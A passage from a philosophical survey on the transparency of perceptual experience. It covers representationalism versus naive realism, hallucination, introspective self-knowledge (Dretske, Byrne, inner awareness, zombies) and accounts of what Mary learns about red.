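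Dorsch thinks representationalists should also reject the third claim. On his version of representationalism, a perceptual experience takes its objects to be present, whether or not they are, and someone who imagines the experience will by default take them to be present in the imagined situation. The person can cancel this by adding that the tree is a hallucination. If Dorsch is right, the falling rock fits both theories. But he thinks many current versions of representationalism can't explain it this way, so Martin's argument still counts against them.

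### The argument from hallucination

Naive realists face their greatest difficulty when there is no tree. The argument from hallucination against them runs:

1. Someone could hallucinate a tree and be unable to tell this from seeing one, although no tree is part of the hallucination.
2. In principle, a scientist could produce the hallucination by putting the person's brain into the same state it is in when they see a tree.
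3. Experiences with the same immediate cause in the brain are of the same fundamental kind.
4. So seeing a tree is the same fundamental kind of experience as the hallucination.
5. So a tree is not an essential part of the experience of seeing one.

Naive realists usually reject the third step and hold that seeing and hallucinating are different kinds of experience, a view called disjunctivism. Two experiences could involve the same brain state even though only one of them relates the person to a tree, just as a forged banknote can be physically identical to a genuine one without having come from the mint.

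If the brain state is enough to explain what the hallucination is like, the same state seems enough to explain what seeing a tree is like, and the tree becomes irrelevant. Martin later answered that all we can say about such a hallucination in mental terms is that the person can't distinguish it by reflection from seeing a tree. Loar finds this hard to believe, because the two experiences seem to have something positive in common. But people can fail to notice a difference, which isn't the same as observing that there is none.

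Papineau (2023), in *Précis of The Metaphysics of Sensory Experience*, thinks that naive realists can't coherently allow for conscious differences that introspection doesn't reveal. If this is a serious objection, it also applies to representationalists who say that the look of the sky would slowly change on Inverted Earth without the traveller noticing. Papineau also objects that perceivers can see events long past. An astronomer may see a star that exploded centuries ago, and it is odd to call the star part of an experience happening now, though perhaps no odder than being related to a dead great-grandparent.

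His remaining objection is harder to answer. The similarity of two experiences seems to depend on the similarity of the brain states, not of the objects perceived. For instance, two surfaces that reflect very different mixtures of light can look exactly the same colour. Naive realists have to explain why the brain makes such a difference if the phenomenal character of the experience comes from the surfaces.

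### One account for seeing and hallucinating

Bordini mentions three reasons why people have taken transparency to favour representationalism over naive realism, but considers none of them conclusive. First, representationalists can say that a good hallucination and a case of seeing represent the same things. Second, representationalism applies to all experiences, while naive realism is only a theory of perception. The third reason is historical, since naive realism was not one of the options when Harman and Tye first used the argument against qualia.

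Loar argues that representationalists can't easily say what the two experiences share. Harman would say both have an intentional object, although in one case the object doesn't exist. But when someone sees a tennis ball, light links the ball to their experience, and without a link of this kind the experience wouldn't be of that ball. A non-existent ball can't reflect light, so Loar thinks no single relation connects experiences to both real and unreal balls.

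Tye says instead that the two experiences represent the same properties, which nothing need actually have. Papineau doubts that such properties could be present in a conscious experience, which happens at a particular time and place and has causes and effects. Mendelovici (2023), in *Truth and Content in Sensory Experience*, states his general argument in three steps:

1. Having a conscious sensory property is a concrete fact with causes and effects.
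2. Having a representational property is an abstract fact, which can't be a cause or an effect.
3. So conscious sensory properties are not representational properties.

The second step is doubtful. A suitcase that weighs 30 kilograms stands in a relation to the number 30, which is abstract, but its weight can still break a shelf. The number only classifies the weight. Representationalists can say that contents classify experiences in the same way.

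This answer creates a problem for anyone who relies on transparency, though. If redness merely classifies an experience, as the number 30 can classify a suitcase without being inside it, then a person who hallucinates a tomato need not have redness present to their mind. Tye can then no longer say that they simply find redness through introspection.

### Phenomenal intentionality and paint

Mendelovici accepts much of Papineau's criticism but is still a kind of representationalist. She distinguishes two senses of "representation". A state might represent by having conditions under which it is true or accurate, or by having a content, meaning something the person thinks or experiences, which is what a cartoonist draws in a thought bubble. She thinks experiences have contents in the second sense because of their phenomenal character, and that this doesn't require a relation to anything in the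 world.

On this view, people can find only the content of their experience, which is not the tree itself. It is then difficult to explain how that content could match a real tree. Mendelovici accepts that explaining how experience relates to the world is much harder than Papineau thinks.

Papineau defended his view in a 2021 book and summarises it as "it's all paint". Block thinks experiences have intrinsic qualities in addition to representing things, whereas Papineau thinks those qualities are all there is to the nature of an experience. He accepts that experiences represent trees, but thinks they do so as sentences do. The marks that make up "Elvis once visited Paris" could have meant something else or nothing, and an experience could likewise have felt the same without representing a tree.

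Papineau argues that transparency doesn't refute this view, because if the view is true, we should expect that nobody finds any paint. Introspecting is a kind of thinking, and an experience doesn't usually change just because the person starts to think about it. If the experience contains only paint, people can't find the paint by turning their attention away from something else in it.

This explains why trying to look inward changes nothing, but not yet why the green seems to be on the tree. Pautz argues that visual experiences, unlike headaches, essentially involve things seeming to be present in space, and asks whether someone who takes experiences to be internal states can account for this.

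Papineau borrows part of an answer from Katalin Farkas. Experiences of colour and shape change in orderly ways as people move, and they form stable clusters that behave much as objects do. Pains and after-images are less orderly. Papineau thinks this order inclines people to mistake parts of their experience for things outside the mind.

Order alone can't make an experience seem to be of something outside us. Someone whose knee hurts whenever they climb a stair can predict the pain perfectly, but the pain never seems like a feature of the stair. Papineau can reply that the patterns in vision are far richer. It is still unclear how any amount of order within an experience would make it seem to be *of* a tree several metres away, and defenders of the other views can fairly say they explain this more directly.

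### What follows, and what is only the best explanation

Bordini's *Introspection and the Transparency of Experience* appeared in 2026 as a chapter of Giustina's *The Routledge Handbook of Introspection*. Bordini concludes that Harman and Tye's version of transparency relies on substantial and controversial theoretical assumptions that introspection cannot establish. One is that properties that seem external really are external. Another is that introspection would reveal any further features of an experience that mattered to what it is like.

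Only limited conclusions therefore follow deductively. If everything people are aware of in seeing *seems* to be outside them, then anyone who locates colours in the mind has to say that ordinary vision misleads people about where colours are. Howell (2019) accepts a consequence of this sort. He thinks that introspection supports only a weak form of transparency, which has no obvious implications for whether sensory intermediaries exist. But he also thinks that this weak form leads to an error theory of perception when combined with his account of how things are for the perceiver. Transparency doesn't show that an error theory is false, though such a theory may be unattractive.

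If ultra-strong transparency is also true, nobody can introspect qualia. If qualia are by definition features that people can introspect, then there are none. But Shoemaker's qualia, which people are not directly aware of, could still exist. Neither representationalism nor naive realism follows.

To use this observation to support a theory, philosophers have to argue that the theory best explains why people who attend to their experience of a tree find only the tree. Tye argues in this way that colours seem to be outside us because they are outside us, and Gow disputes the inference. Each theory has some explanation of the observation, so the choice between them depends mostly on other things, such as what they say about hallucination and how well they fit the brain's role in perception.

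Appearances may do little to help us choose between theories of perception, as a story Elizabeth Anscombe told about Wittgenstein illustrates. He asked her why people say it was natural to think that the sun went round the earth. She supposed it was because it looked that way, and he asked how it would have looked if it had looked as though the earth was turning. Raleigh argues in *Understanding How Experience “Seems”* that one common way of appealing to how experience seems gives naive realists no advantage over sense-datum theorists. To gain one, a naive realist would have to say how seeing a tree would seem different if people were really aware of sense-data that looked exactly like trees.

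## Knowing one's own experience by attending to the world, 1994–2026

A person who tries to attend to their experience of a tree, and finds only the tree, still knows that they are seeing it. Harman and Tye have to explain this knowledge without saying that people observe their experiences. The usual explanation is that people learn about their experiences by attending to the things they experience.

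### Better knowledge and a different method

If someone says they think there is beer in the fridge, we might ask why they think so, but it would be odd to ask how they know that they think so. Edward Mark gives this example in *Looking Without to See Within*, on the Blog of the APA, and distinguishes two ways self-knowledge seems special. People have *privileged* access to their own minds if their beliefs about their own mental states are more likely to be knowledge than their beliefs about other minds or everyday objects. They have *peculiar* access if they know their own minds by a method that other people can't use in the same way.

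Either kind of access could exist without the other. A man may predict his own temper better than a stranger can, but only because he has seen more of his own behaviour. And a method that a person can use only on their own mind could still be wrong half the time. So explaining why Eloise's way of knowing her experience is peculiar to her doesn't yet explain why we should take her word for it.

### Reading the gauge

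A driver who sees the fuel gauge at "E" learns that the tank is empty without seeing the tank. This is displaced perception, and in a 1994 paper Dretske argued that introspection works the same way. *Dretske on introspection* (Byrne and Paul, 2015) quotes a passage saying that the things people perceive to learn about their own minds are "seldom internal and never mental".

The driver also needs what Dretske called a connecting belief, in this case that the pointer is at "E" when the tank is empty. Someone without this belief would see the same dial and learn nothing about the fuel. If Eloise learns about her experience in the same way, she starts from the fact that the tree is green and ends with the belief that she is seeing it as green, and she needs a connecting belief to get from one to the other. Aydede (2002), in *Is Introspection Inferential?*, looks for one that would work. Applied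 to the tree, the candidates are:

| Connecting belief | Problem |
|---|---|
| If the tree is green, I am seeing it as green. | The tree is still green when Eloise shuts her eyes. |
| If I believe that the tree is green, I am seeing it as green. | She might believe it because a friend told her. |
| If I have come to believe that the tree is green without inferring it, I am seeing it as green. | She has to know how she came to believe it. |

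The last candidate is the most promising. Eloise could have learned by watching other people that they detect colours with their eyes and sounds with their ears. But to use this belief, she must already know what she believes and whether she inferred it. Aydede asks why someone who can know that much about her own mind directly couldn't know about her experience directly too.

Dretske himself noticed that introspection differs from reading a gauge. If the fuel gauge is stuck at "E", the driver doesn't know that the tank is empty, even if it happens to be. But if a white wall looks green to Eloise because of the lighting, she can still know that she is seeing it as green. Her conclusion doesn't depend on whether the belief she started from is true.

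Dretske explained this by imagining a pressure gauge that could find out about its own states. Suppose the pressure in a tank is 14 pounds per square inch, but the gauge is in the state it would normally be in at 10. An engineer who wants to know what this state represents has to find out how the gauge responds when it is working properly. The gauge would only have to consider the tank. It would wrongly take the pressure to be 10, but 10 is what its state represents, so it would still be right about its own state.

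This is a neat explanation of peculiar access. Eloise's doctor has to work out what her brain states represent, while Eloise only has to look at the tree. But it also shows that she relies on a fact about herself, namely how she takes the tree to be, whether or not it is that way. So the tree isn't her evidence in the way that the pointer is the driver's. Byrne and Paul question Dretske's claim that a mistaken perception can lead to knowledge here, since people don't usually gain knowledge by reasoning from something false. They leave their students to work out what the connecting beliefs are.

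Tye adopted a version of displaced perception in 2000 but denied that it involves inference. On his view, a reliable process starts from the content of an experience and produces the belief that one is having an experience with that content. Aydede objects that this doesn't explain how the process works. Tye's proposal needs no connecting belief, but the process it describes responds to Eloise's experience, not to the tree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* (2010) compares it to theories on which the mind monitors its own states. Such a monitor needn't be an inner eye, so Tye can still say that Eloise is aware only of the tree. But her looking at the tree then no longer explains how she knows that she sees it.

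Andreas Kemmerling raised a related problem for Dretske in 1999, as reported in *Dretske on transparency* (Metzinger 2019). Suppose someone sees a shirt as blue. If this experience also indicates that the person is representing the shirt as blue, it indicates itself. Kemmerling thought either nothing is a natural sign of itself, or everything is, in which case self-indication is trivial.

Dretske could say instead that a further belief does the indicating. But then, according to Kemmerling, the belief can't also have the function of indicating the colour of the shirt. If a white shirt looks blue in coloured light, a state that tracks how the person represents the shirt should register blue, but a state that tracks the shirt's colour should not. Metzinger concludes that Dretske's model is untenable as it stands. The objection is serious if a single state must have both functions, but Dretske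 could assign them to two beliefs, one about the shirt and one about the experience. He would then have to explain what makes the belief about the experience match the experience, and the obvious answer is a reliable process like Tye's.

### From the world to one's beliefs

In *The Varieties of Reference* (1982), Gareth Evans described how one can find out what one believes by thinking about the world rather than about one's own mind. If someone asks whether you think there will be a third world war, you consider the same things, such as armies and treaties, as you would if they had asked whether there *will* be one.

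Byrne turned this procedure into a rule: if p, believe that you believe that p. He compares it to an ordinary rule such as "If the doorbell rings, believe that there is someone at the door." The doorbell rule can mislead people, because children sometimes ring and run away. Byrne's rule can't mislead anyone in this way, because nobody can recognise that a tree is an oak without believing that it is an oak. A person who follows the rule therefore ends up with a true belief about what they believe. Even if Eloise mistakes an elm for an oak, her conclusion that she believes it is an oak is true.

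The rule explains both kinds of access because it is very reliable and works only for the person using it. Eloise's opinion about the tree reveals little about what her neighbour thinks.

Matthew Boyle nevertheless called the inference "mad". There are countless oaks that nobody has beliefs about, so the fact that a tree is an oak is hardly a reason to think that someone believes it is. Eloise would have a better reason if she started from the fact that she has *accepted* that the tree is an oak, but then she would already know what she believes. Byrne can reply that a rule can produce knowledge by being reliable, even if its starting point would be poor evidence for anyone else. People who think knowledge requires good reasons won't accept this, but they will struggle to say what reason Eloise does have.

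Richard Moran tried to avoid the problem by comparing such questions to asking oneself what to order in a restaurant. The diner answers by deciding, whereas a guest at a dinner party has to find out what the host is cooking. Moran thinks that people, like the diner, know what they believe by making up their minds. Even if he is right about belief, his account doesn't extend to perception, because Eloise can't decide that the tree will look green.

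### Byrne's rule for seeing

Evans suggested a procedure for knowing one's own perceptual experience, which *The Lamp that Illuminates Itself* (Silins 2026) illustrates with a decoy duck. If you know that the duck on the lake is a decoy, you can find out how it looks to you by setting that knowledge aside, asking what you would otherwise judge to be there, and putting "it seems to me as though" in front of the answer. Evans thought that when we know that we see a tree, we are aware of "nothing but a tree".

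Byrne again proposed a rule. *Premium economy* sets it out, and in slightly simpler notation it is:

*If V(x) and x is an F, believe that you see an F.*

Here V(x) stands for the content of a visual experience. When Eloise looks at the tree, the content might be that x is tall, green, forked near the top and straight ahead. She recognises that x has these features and is a tree, and concludes that she sees a tree.

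These facts don't imply that anyone sees the tree, which would be just as tall and forked if nobody saw it. But the rule could still be reliable, because people seldom get such information except by seeing. A friend on the telephone could tell Eloise that there is a tall, green tree ahead of her, but not the exact shade of every leaf or curve of every branch. The rule is less convincing for a brief glimpse of a grey shape in fog, which a friend could describe almost completely.

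Eloise also has to know that she is seeing the tree and not hearing or touching it. Aydede points out that people can detect some properties, such as being round, with more than one sense. From the fact that a ball is round, Eloise can't work out whether she saw or felt its shape. Dretske told Aydede that he thought no property is perceptible by more than one sense, which Aydede considered a serious drawback. Byrne's rule can handle the case without Dretske's claim, since the content of a visual experience of a ball includes its colour as well as its shape. But the rule then depends on the disputed claim that experiences of different senses always differ in what they represent, which Tye and Crane also disagree about in the case of the cube in the hand.

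Hallucinations that fool people aren't a problem for the rule. If Eloise hallucinates a tree and takes it to be real, she will mistakenly conclude that she sees a tree, and people do make this mistake. Illusions that don't fool people are harder for Byrne. Someone looking at a half-submerged oar may know that it is straight, and can also know that they see an oar. But the content of their experience is that something is bent, and they don't seem to believe that, so it is unclear how they could use the rule.

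Byrne's solution is that every experience involves believing its content. The person therefore believes both that the oar is straight and that it is bent, but the first belief suppresses the second, which has little influence on what they say or do. *Premium economy* objects that this requires exactly the right amount of suppression. The person can't use the belief that the oar is bent to learn what they see if it is too weak, and if it is too strong, it should also affect their plans and make them irrational. Byrne could reply that a belief might affect one process and not others. This is possible, but he would then need evidence for the hidden belief other than that his theory requires it.

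Evans's procedure doesn't require contradictory beliefs, since the person only asks what they *would* judge if they didn't know about refraction. But to do this, they have to decide which information to set aside, and that seems to require already knowing which information comes from sight.

*Premium economy* proposes a simpler account, on which attending to something gives a person justification to believe that they see it, under some descriptions. Someone who attends to Joe Biden has immediate justification to believe "I see that." If they know who Biden is, they also have justification to believe that they see the 46th US president. If they don't know where he was born, they have no justification to believe that they see someone born in Scranton. Macbeth counts as attending to his hallucinated dagger, so the account doesn't require anyone to believe that the dagger exists or that a straight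 oar in water is bent. The drawback is that the justification now comes from the experience rather than from facts about the oar. We still need an explanation of why an experience of an oar should justify a belief about seeing as well as beliefs about oars.

### How do you know you are not a zombie?

In 2003 Dretske raised a problem for his own side in *How Do You Know You Are Not a Zombie?* A zombie, in this sense, is a being that looks and behaves like a person but has no experience. A handout for an MIT seminar, MIT's *Perception* (2015), presents his argument in steps. With the conclusion added, it runs roughly as follows:

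1. If Eloise knows that she sees a tree, she is aware of something that is good evidence that she sees it.
2. Perception makes her aware only of mind-independent things and their properties.
3. These things are no evidence that she sees them, since they would be the same if she were a zombie.
4. She is not aware of her experience in any other way.
5. So Eloise doesn't know that she sees a tree.

Dretske didn't accept the conclusion. He thought people obviously know they are not zombies, and he wanted to know how. His pressure gauge example shows how Eloise could know *what* her experience represents, given that she has one, but not how she knows she has one. Dretske distinguished the content of awareness, such as the tree's being green, from the awareness of that content. Looking at the tree gives Eloise plenty of information about the content, but seemingly none about the awareness.

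Byrne's rule has the same limitation. A zombie that took in information through its eyes could have something like beliefs about a tall, forked tree, and could conclude that it sees a tree. If seeing requires experience, the zombie would be wrong, even though it followed the same steps as Eloise.

Stoljar's *Knowledge of Perception* starts from an everyday case. A father watching his son do somersaults asks himself whether he is watching his son do somersaults. Obviously, he would come to know that he is. So at least one premise of the zombie argument must be false, but the example doesn't show which.

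Tye and Byrne should reject the first premise. A method that would fail for a zombie can still give a person knowledge, just as sight can give Eloise knowledge of a tree although a perfect hallucination would have deceived her. This reply fits what most philosophers say about other kinds of knowledge, but it seems to underrate how certain we are that we have experiences. Eloise can admit that she might be hallucinating the tree, but she can't take seriously the idea that she might have no experience at all, even though, if the reply is right, she has nothing to go on that a zombie would lack.

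### Does every experience include awareness of itself?

The other response is that Eloise is aware of her experience, though not by observing it. Many philosophers have held that people have *inner awareness*, meaning awareness of every conscious state they are in. In the seventh century the Indian Buddhist philosopher Dharmakīrti compared awareness to a lamp, which lights up itself as well as other things. Silins defends a version of this view on which people are aware of their experiences *because* those experiences are conscious. David Rosenthal and other higher-order theorists say instead that a state is conscious because the person is aware of it. On both accounts, Eloise is aware of something that a zombie lacks.

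Boyle uses inner awareness to explain how someone can reasonably move from "This cat is yellow" to "I see a yellow cat." He thinks that anyone who thinks of the cat as *this* cat is already implicitly aware of seeing it, and that the move only makes this awareness explicit. *Premium economy* objects that even if the thought depends on seeing the cat, it doesn't follow that the thought depends on being aware of seeing it.

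Inner awareness is hard to reconcile with transparency. Tye has to reject inner awareness because he denies that people are aware of their experiences at all. Gottlieb (2016), in *Transitivity and Transparency*, argues that higher-order theorists can't accept even a cautious version of transparency, on which people can't be aware of some experiences in a specified way, such as directly. In his view, any sense of "aware" weak enough to avoid the conflict is too weak to support their theory. Dewalque, in *On Noticing Transparent States*, thinks the two ideas are compatible if people can notice their experiences but can't attend to them. He credits Broad with the similar suggestion that someone who hears a noise may feel their hearing of it without being able to single out the hearing for inspection, as they can the noise.

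This shows that people who search for their experience and find only the tree might still have inner awareness, but it gives us no reason to think that they do. One traditional argument for inner awareness is that conscious states must include awareness of themselves, because otherwise people would need a second conscious state to be aware of the first, a third to be aware of the second, and so on without end. Silins accepts inner awareness but doesn't think this argument establishes it. As Rosenthal pointed out, the state that makes someone aware of an experience might not itself be conscious, in which case no third state is needed.

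In 2024 Anna Giustina and Uriah Kriegel offered a different argument, which concerns attention:

1. People can attend to any of their current conscious states just by shifting their attention.
2. People can't attend to something just by deciding to shift their attention to it unless they are already aware of it.
3. So people are aware of all their current conscious states.

The second premise is plausible. Someone listening to jazz with their eyes closed can turn their attention from the trombone to the piano without doing anything else, but only because they could already hear the piano. Stoljar had objected to a simpler version of the argument, saying that he could attend to what was in his pocket without already being aware of it. Giustina and Kriegel reply that he would first have to put his hand in his pocket, which is more than a shift of attention.

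The problem is the first premise. Giustina and Kriegel describe a patient in a dentist's waiting room who shifts their attention from the magazines to their toothache, their bad mood or the way the orange coffee table looks to them. Tye would say that a patient who attends to how the table looks is still attending to the table. Giustina and Kriegel think it is an extraordinarily strong claim that people can never attend to any feature of any experience, and moods make that claim look implausible. But their conclusion is about *every* conscious state, so the premise must also hold for seeing a table. Dewalque believes in inner awareness, but he would also have to reject the premise because he thinks some experiences can't be objects of attention.

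Giustina, in *A Defense of Inner Awareness*, and Kriegel have revived an argument from memory that the Buddhist philosopher Dignāga gave in the sixth century. Its premises are that people can remember an event only if they were aware of it when it happened, and that they could later remember any conscious experience they have. If so, people are aware of all their conscious experiences when they have them. On this view, someone who remembers a car accident can recall the car and the bang, and also how the car looked and how the bang sounded to them.

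Giustina supports this with an example in which an illusion makes a red car look green to a witness. Years later, the witness seems to remember a red car. This memory is surely false, although the car was red. Giustina argues that if people could remember only external events, and not their experiences of them, the memory would have to count as accurate.

A critic replied in 2025 that the example counts only against the claim that everything people are aware of really is outside them, not Gow's more modest claim that it all seems to be. The car appeared green at the time of the accident and the witness misremembers how it appeared, so we don't need to suppose that they were also aware of an experience of the car.

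This reply seems right. Defenders of the memory argument can say that the witness who remembers how the car looked also remembers the experience, even if the witness can't tell the two apart. But the argument was meant to give people who doubt inner awareness a reason to believe in it, and those people will see no need to add a memory of the experience to a memory of how the car looked.

In *Is There a Persuasive Argument for an Inner Awareness Theory of Consciousness?*, Stoljar reviewed the main arguments for inner awareness and found none persuasive. A speaker at the AAP conference in July 2026 described the debate as deadlocked, because sceptics always find another explanation of the facts about memory, attention and self-knowledge that are supposed to support inner awareness. Since these arguments fail, we can't simply assume inner awareness to answer Dretske, though it may still exist.

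### Is a special method enough?

People can use a first-person method and still be badly wrong. Metzinger describes patients with Anton-Babinski syndrome, who are blind because of damage to the visual cortex but consistently deny it. They don't seem to have concluded that they can see by watching their own behaviour, which would show them that they can't. Their doctors, who do watch their behaviour, can tell that they are blind. A difference in method therefore can't explain first-person authority by itself. The method also has to be reliable, and people have to be able to use it properly.

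People do not have authority about everything in their minds, either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes research in which Richard Nisbett, Timothy Wilson and colleagues asked shoppers why they had chosen a particular pair of stockings. The position of the stockings had influenced the choice, but the shoppers denied this when the researchers suggested it. Nisbett and Wilson still thought that people could know their current sensations with near certainty.

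For belief, Byrne's rule explains why a first-person method should be so reliable, because following the rule guarantees a true answer. For perception, the explanation only partly succeeds. When Eloise says how the tree looks to her, she draws on the same information about the tree that her experience gives her. Her report can be right even if this information is wrong. This gives her an advantage over her doctor and doesn't require her experience to have any private properties. But her report is reliable only if something in her makes her beliefs about her experiences match those experiences, which apparently doesn't happen in patients with Anton-Babinski syndrome.

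The method explains least about how Eloise knows that she has experiences at all, which is what she is surest of. Tye and Byrne can say that she knows this because she reliably forms such beliefs only when she has experiences. But a zombie could be just as sure that it has experiences, so Tye and Byrne still have to explain why Eloise's certainty seems to her to rest on something no zombie could have.

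## Explaining the two perspectives without private properties, 1985–2026

Eloise's reports of how the tree looks to her can be reliable even if her experience has no private properties. But this doesn't explain why her doctor, who may know far more about her visual system than she does, might still not know what it is like for her to see green. Knut Nordby, a colour-blind vision scientist who studied colour, was nearly in this position. *Phenomenal Concepts and Phenomenal Knowledge*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, compares him to Mary, who knows every physical fact about colour vision before she first sees red.

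Many philosophers think that the scientist and the perceiver learn about the same facts in two different ways. If that is right, these philosophers should be able to say what Mary gains when she leaves her room.

### Learning how

In 1980 Laurence Nemirow proposed that knowing what an experience is like means knowing how to imagine it. David Lewis developed the idea in "What Experience Teaches" (1988), using the taste of Vegemite. People who have never tasted it can't learn what it is like from lessons. Once they have tasted it, they can remember, imagine and recognise the taste. Lewis thought these abilities were all they had gained. On his view, Mary also gains abilities without learning a new fact, just as a child can learn to ride a bicycle without learning a new fact about bicycles.

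Lewis also pointed out that if Mary's textbooks had covered non-physical things, such as the soul and its special properties, she could have learned all of it and still not known what it is like to see red. So if her ignorance is evidence against physicalism, it seems equally good evidence against any other theory that someone could write down. Lewis thought this was a reason to doubt that she lacks information at all.

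Two examples suggest that someone can have the knowledge without the abilities, and vice versa. In 2000 Tye pointed out that people can see many more shades than they can remember. While Mary stares at a particular shade of red, she knows what it is like to see that shade. A minute later she can't imagine it accurately or tell it from a very similar one. Earl Conee had described the reverse case in 1994. Someone who is good at visualising colours may be able to imagine a shade of red that falls between two shades they have seen. Until they imagine it, they have the ability but don't know what it is like to see that shade.

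Lewis could say that Mary has other abilities while she is looking at the shade, such as matching it to a sample. But she seems to be able to match it because she knows how it looks. Loar raised a different problem. Mary can wonder whether tomatoes look *like this* to other people, and can reason about what would follow if they did. Abilities aren't true or false, so they can't be premises of an argument. Mary surely gains the abilities Lewis lists, but she also seems to gain a thought she couldn't have had before.

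### New concepts for old facts

Perhaps Mary's new thought is about something she already knew under another description. Physicalists have often compared this to heat, which turned out to be the motion of molecules.

Chalmers (2006), in *Phenomenal Concepts and the Explanatory Gap*, explains why the comparison with heat is awkward. People first picked out heat by its effects. If Mary picks out a brain process by how it feels, its feel also seems to be a further property, which her textbooks may have left out. This is close to the objection Smart credited to Max Black.

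Loar tried to answer it in "Phenomenal States" (1990). A hiker who knows no botany can learn to recognise a certain cactus as "one of those", while a botanist thinks of the same cactus in terms of its biology. Loar thought that Mary's new concept is like the hiker's, except that the hiker picks out the cactus by how it looks, while Mary picks out her experience by means of the experience itself, not by any further property. Her new concept and her old scientific one can therefore pick out the same brain state, and she couldn't have deduced this in her room because nothing in the scientific concept leads to the new one.

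Papineau compares phenomenal concepts to quotation. Just as a sentence about the word "red" can display the word between quotation marks, Mary's new concept has the form "that state: ___", with an experience filling the blank. In her room she had no experience of red to put there. He also uses this comparison to explain why physical accounts seem to leave out the feeling. Thinking about pain with a phenomenal concept involves something like a pain, while thinking about C-fibres does not. The scientific thought leaves out the feeling in the sense that it doesn't contain one, but it may still be about the feeling.

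In 2000, Tye explained knowing what an experience is like in terms of both concepts and abilities. While Mary looks at red, she knows what it is like by introspecting and thinking about the character of her experience. Once she looks away, having the abilities Lewis described is enough for her to know this. Tye's view explains how she can know what an exact shade is like while she sees it, even if she can't remember the shade afterward.

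Transparency is a problem for all these accounts. Mary is supposed to think about "that state", but if she can attend only to the tomato, it is unclear how "that" picks out a state of hers. Papineau can answer that the concept picks out the experience by containing it, so Mary doesn't need to attend to the experience. Tye couldn't easily say this, since he thought people form such thoughts by introspection.

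### "I", "here" and "this"

John Perry once pushed his cart around a supermarket, following a trail of sugar and looking for the shopper with the torn sack. Eventually he realised that he was the one making the mess. He could have known everything about that shopper, including the shopper's name, without thinking "*I* am making a mess". His realisation made him stop and check his cart, but there was no hidden fact about the sugar to discover.

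In *Knowledge, Possibility, and Consciousness*, Perry (2001) uses this kind of case to defend what he calls antecedent physicalism. An antecedent physicalist already accepts physicalism and asks whether the Mary case, the possibility of zombies or Kripke's argument about pain is a good enough reason to give it up. Perry thinks none of them is. When Mary sees a tomato and thinks "*this* is what it is like to see red", she may be thinking of the same brain state her textbooks described, just as Perry and the shopper were the same person.

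William Lycan's version explains why other people can't have the same thought Mary has about her own state. He thinks introspection works like an internal monitor that produces a mental word for the state it monitors. Nobody else can use Mary's monitor to refer to her state, just as nobody else can use "I" to refer to Mary. The difference between her knowledge and her doctor's comes from where the monitor is, and the state itself needs no private properties.

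Chalmers objects that Mary's ignorance isn't like Perry's. A store detective watching the cameras would already have known everything Perry later found out about who was spilling the sugar. But a second scientist who knew all the physical facts and had also never seen red wouldn't know what it is like for Mary to see a tomato, despite knowing who and where everyone is. A defender could reply that having seen red is itself a sort of position. That may be true, but "I" and "here" don't help us understand it, because people who have never been to Paris can still be told where it is.

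Chalmers also points out that Mary can think "this state is such-and-such", where "such-and-such" stands for how seeing red feels. The thought seems informative, but if her concept of the feeling were only another way of saying "this", she would just be thinking that this state is this state. Perry and Lycan explain well why Mary's thoughts about herself are hers alone, but she seems to learn something about red that she can share with everyone who has seen it.

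### Translating into one's own terms

In the lecture slides *AI and Philosophy*, Harman (2007) claims that the mind-body problem is an illusion that comes from ignoring two kinds of understanding. Scientists understand things "from the outside" by seeing them as instances of general laws. People understand one another "from the inside" by translating what others think and feel into their own terms. Having one kind of understanding is not enough to have the other.

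The idea of understanding from the inside comes from the German philosopher Wilhelm Dilthey, who called it *das Verstehen*. In Harman's version, understanding another creature's experience means knowing which sort of experience of one's own would correspond to it. In *More on explaining a gap*, Harman says the resulting gap "has no obvious metaphysical implications".

A linguist might record exactly when speakers of a language use a certain word, yet have no word with the same meaning in her own language. More recordings won't supply one, but nobody concludes that the word has a property linguistics can't study. Mary likewise has no term of her own for translating other people's experiences of tomatoes until she is released and sees red. Humans never acquire such a term for a bat's sonar, so they can study bats forever without understanding them from the inside.

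Harman's translation account explains why even a perfect textbook wouldn't have helped Mary, and it doesn't make anything private, since anyone with the right experiences can translate. It applies less clearly to Mary's understanding of her *own* experience. Harman can say that she doesn't need a translation there, just as people don't translate their native language to understand it. But Mary seems to make a discovery when she sees her first tomato, even if she never thinks about anyone else, and the account doesn't identify what she discovers.

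Harman also has to say what makes a translation correct. As a functionalist, he thinks two experiences correspond if they play the same role. He would therefore translate the state of Levine's hydraulic aliens as pain, although Levine thought no evidence could establish that it is pain. Because the translation account relies on functionalism, it can't be used to defend functionalism.

### Meeting red

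Tye gave up phenomenal concepts in *Consciousness Revisited* (2009). His main reason was that people can share a concept by relying on others who understand it better. A patient who wrongly believes that arthritis can occur in the thigh is still thinking about arthritis, because the patient means by the word what doctors mean by it. In the same way, Mary could use other people's concepts in her room to think that seeing red is more like seeing orange than like seeing green. If she already has the concept, she doesn't gain it on her release. A defender of phenomenal concepts can say that she gains a fuller grasp of it, but then has to explain what a fuller grasp involves.

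Tye based his new account on Russell's distinction between knowing things and knowing truths. Someone may know many truths about Paris without knowing Paris. Tye thought Mary knew all the truths about red but didn't know red. On his account, she comes to know it simply by being conscious of it. She gains knowledge, not just an ability, without learning a new fact.

Others had already proposed that Mary gains acquaintance. Paul Churchland argued in 1985 that "knows" has different senses in the two halves of Jackson's argument, and Conee held that Mary becomes acquainted with a quality of experience. But a quality of experience might be the sort of property that physicalists want to avoid. Tye used transparency to propose a different object of acquaintance. If Mary attends to her experience and finds only the colour of the tomato, then that colour must be what is new to her. Red is a public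 property, since tomatoes have it when nobody is looking, Mary's colleagues have known it for years, and instruments in her room could have measured it. On this view, her doctor can find red by looking at the tomato but not by examining her brain, because the colour isn't in her brain.

The account is attractive because it removes the private object. But a case that Nida-Rümelin described in the 1990s suggests that Mary gains more than acquaintance. Marianna, who has also lived without colour, moves into a house with patches of several colours on the walls but no familiar objects. She is now acquainted with red and blue, but she may still wonder which of them is the colour of the sky, and may guess wrong. When she goes outside, she learns that the sky looks *this* way and not *that* way. Tye can reasonably reply that she already knew the truth about the sky under another description, but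 then his account needs something besides acquaintance, similar to the new ways of thinking that he had rejected.

Being acquainted with red may not be the same as knowing what it is like to see red. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes the qualities that an experience represents, such as the red of a tomato, from what it is like to experience them. It notes that Dretske and Tye have used "what it's like" for the quality itself. Someone who distinguishes the two can agree that Mary becomes acquainted with red, and add that she also learns what it is like to see red.

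Tye's account also requires Mary's encounter with red to be conscious. If a machine flashed a red square so briefly that her visual system registered the colour without her noticing anything, she would not come to know red. So the account explains what Mary gains only if we take consciousness for granted, and critics of physicalism say that physicalism can't explain consciousness.

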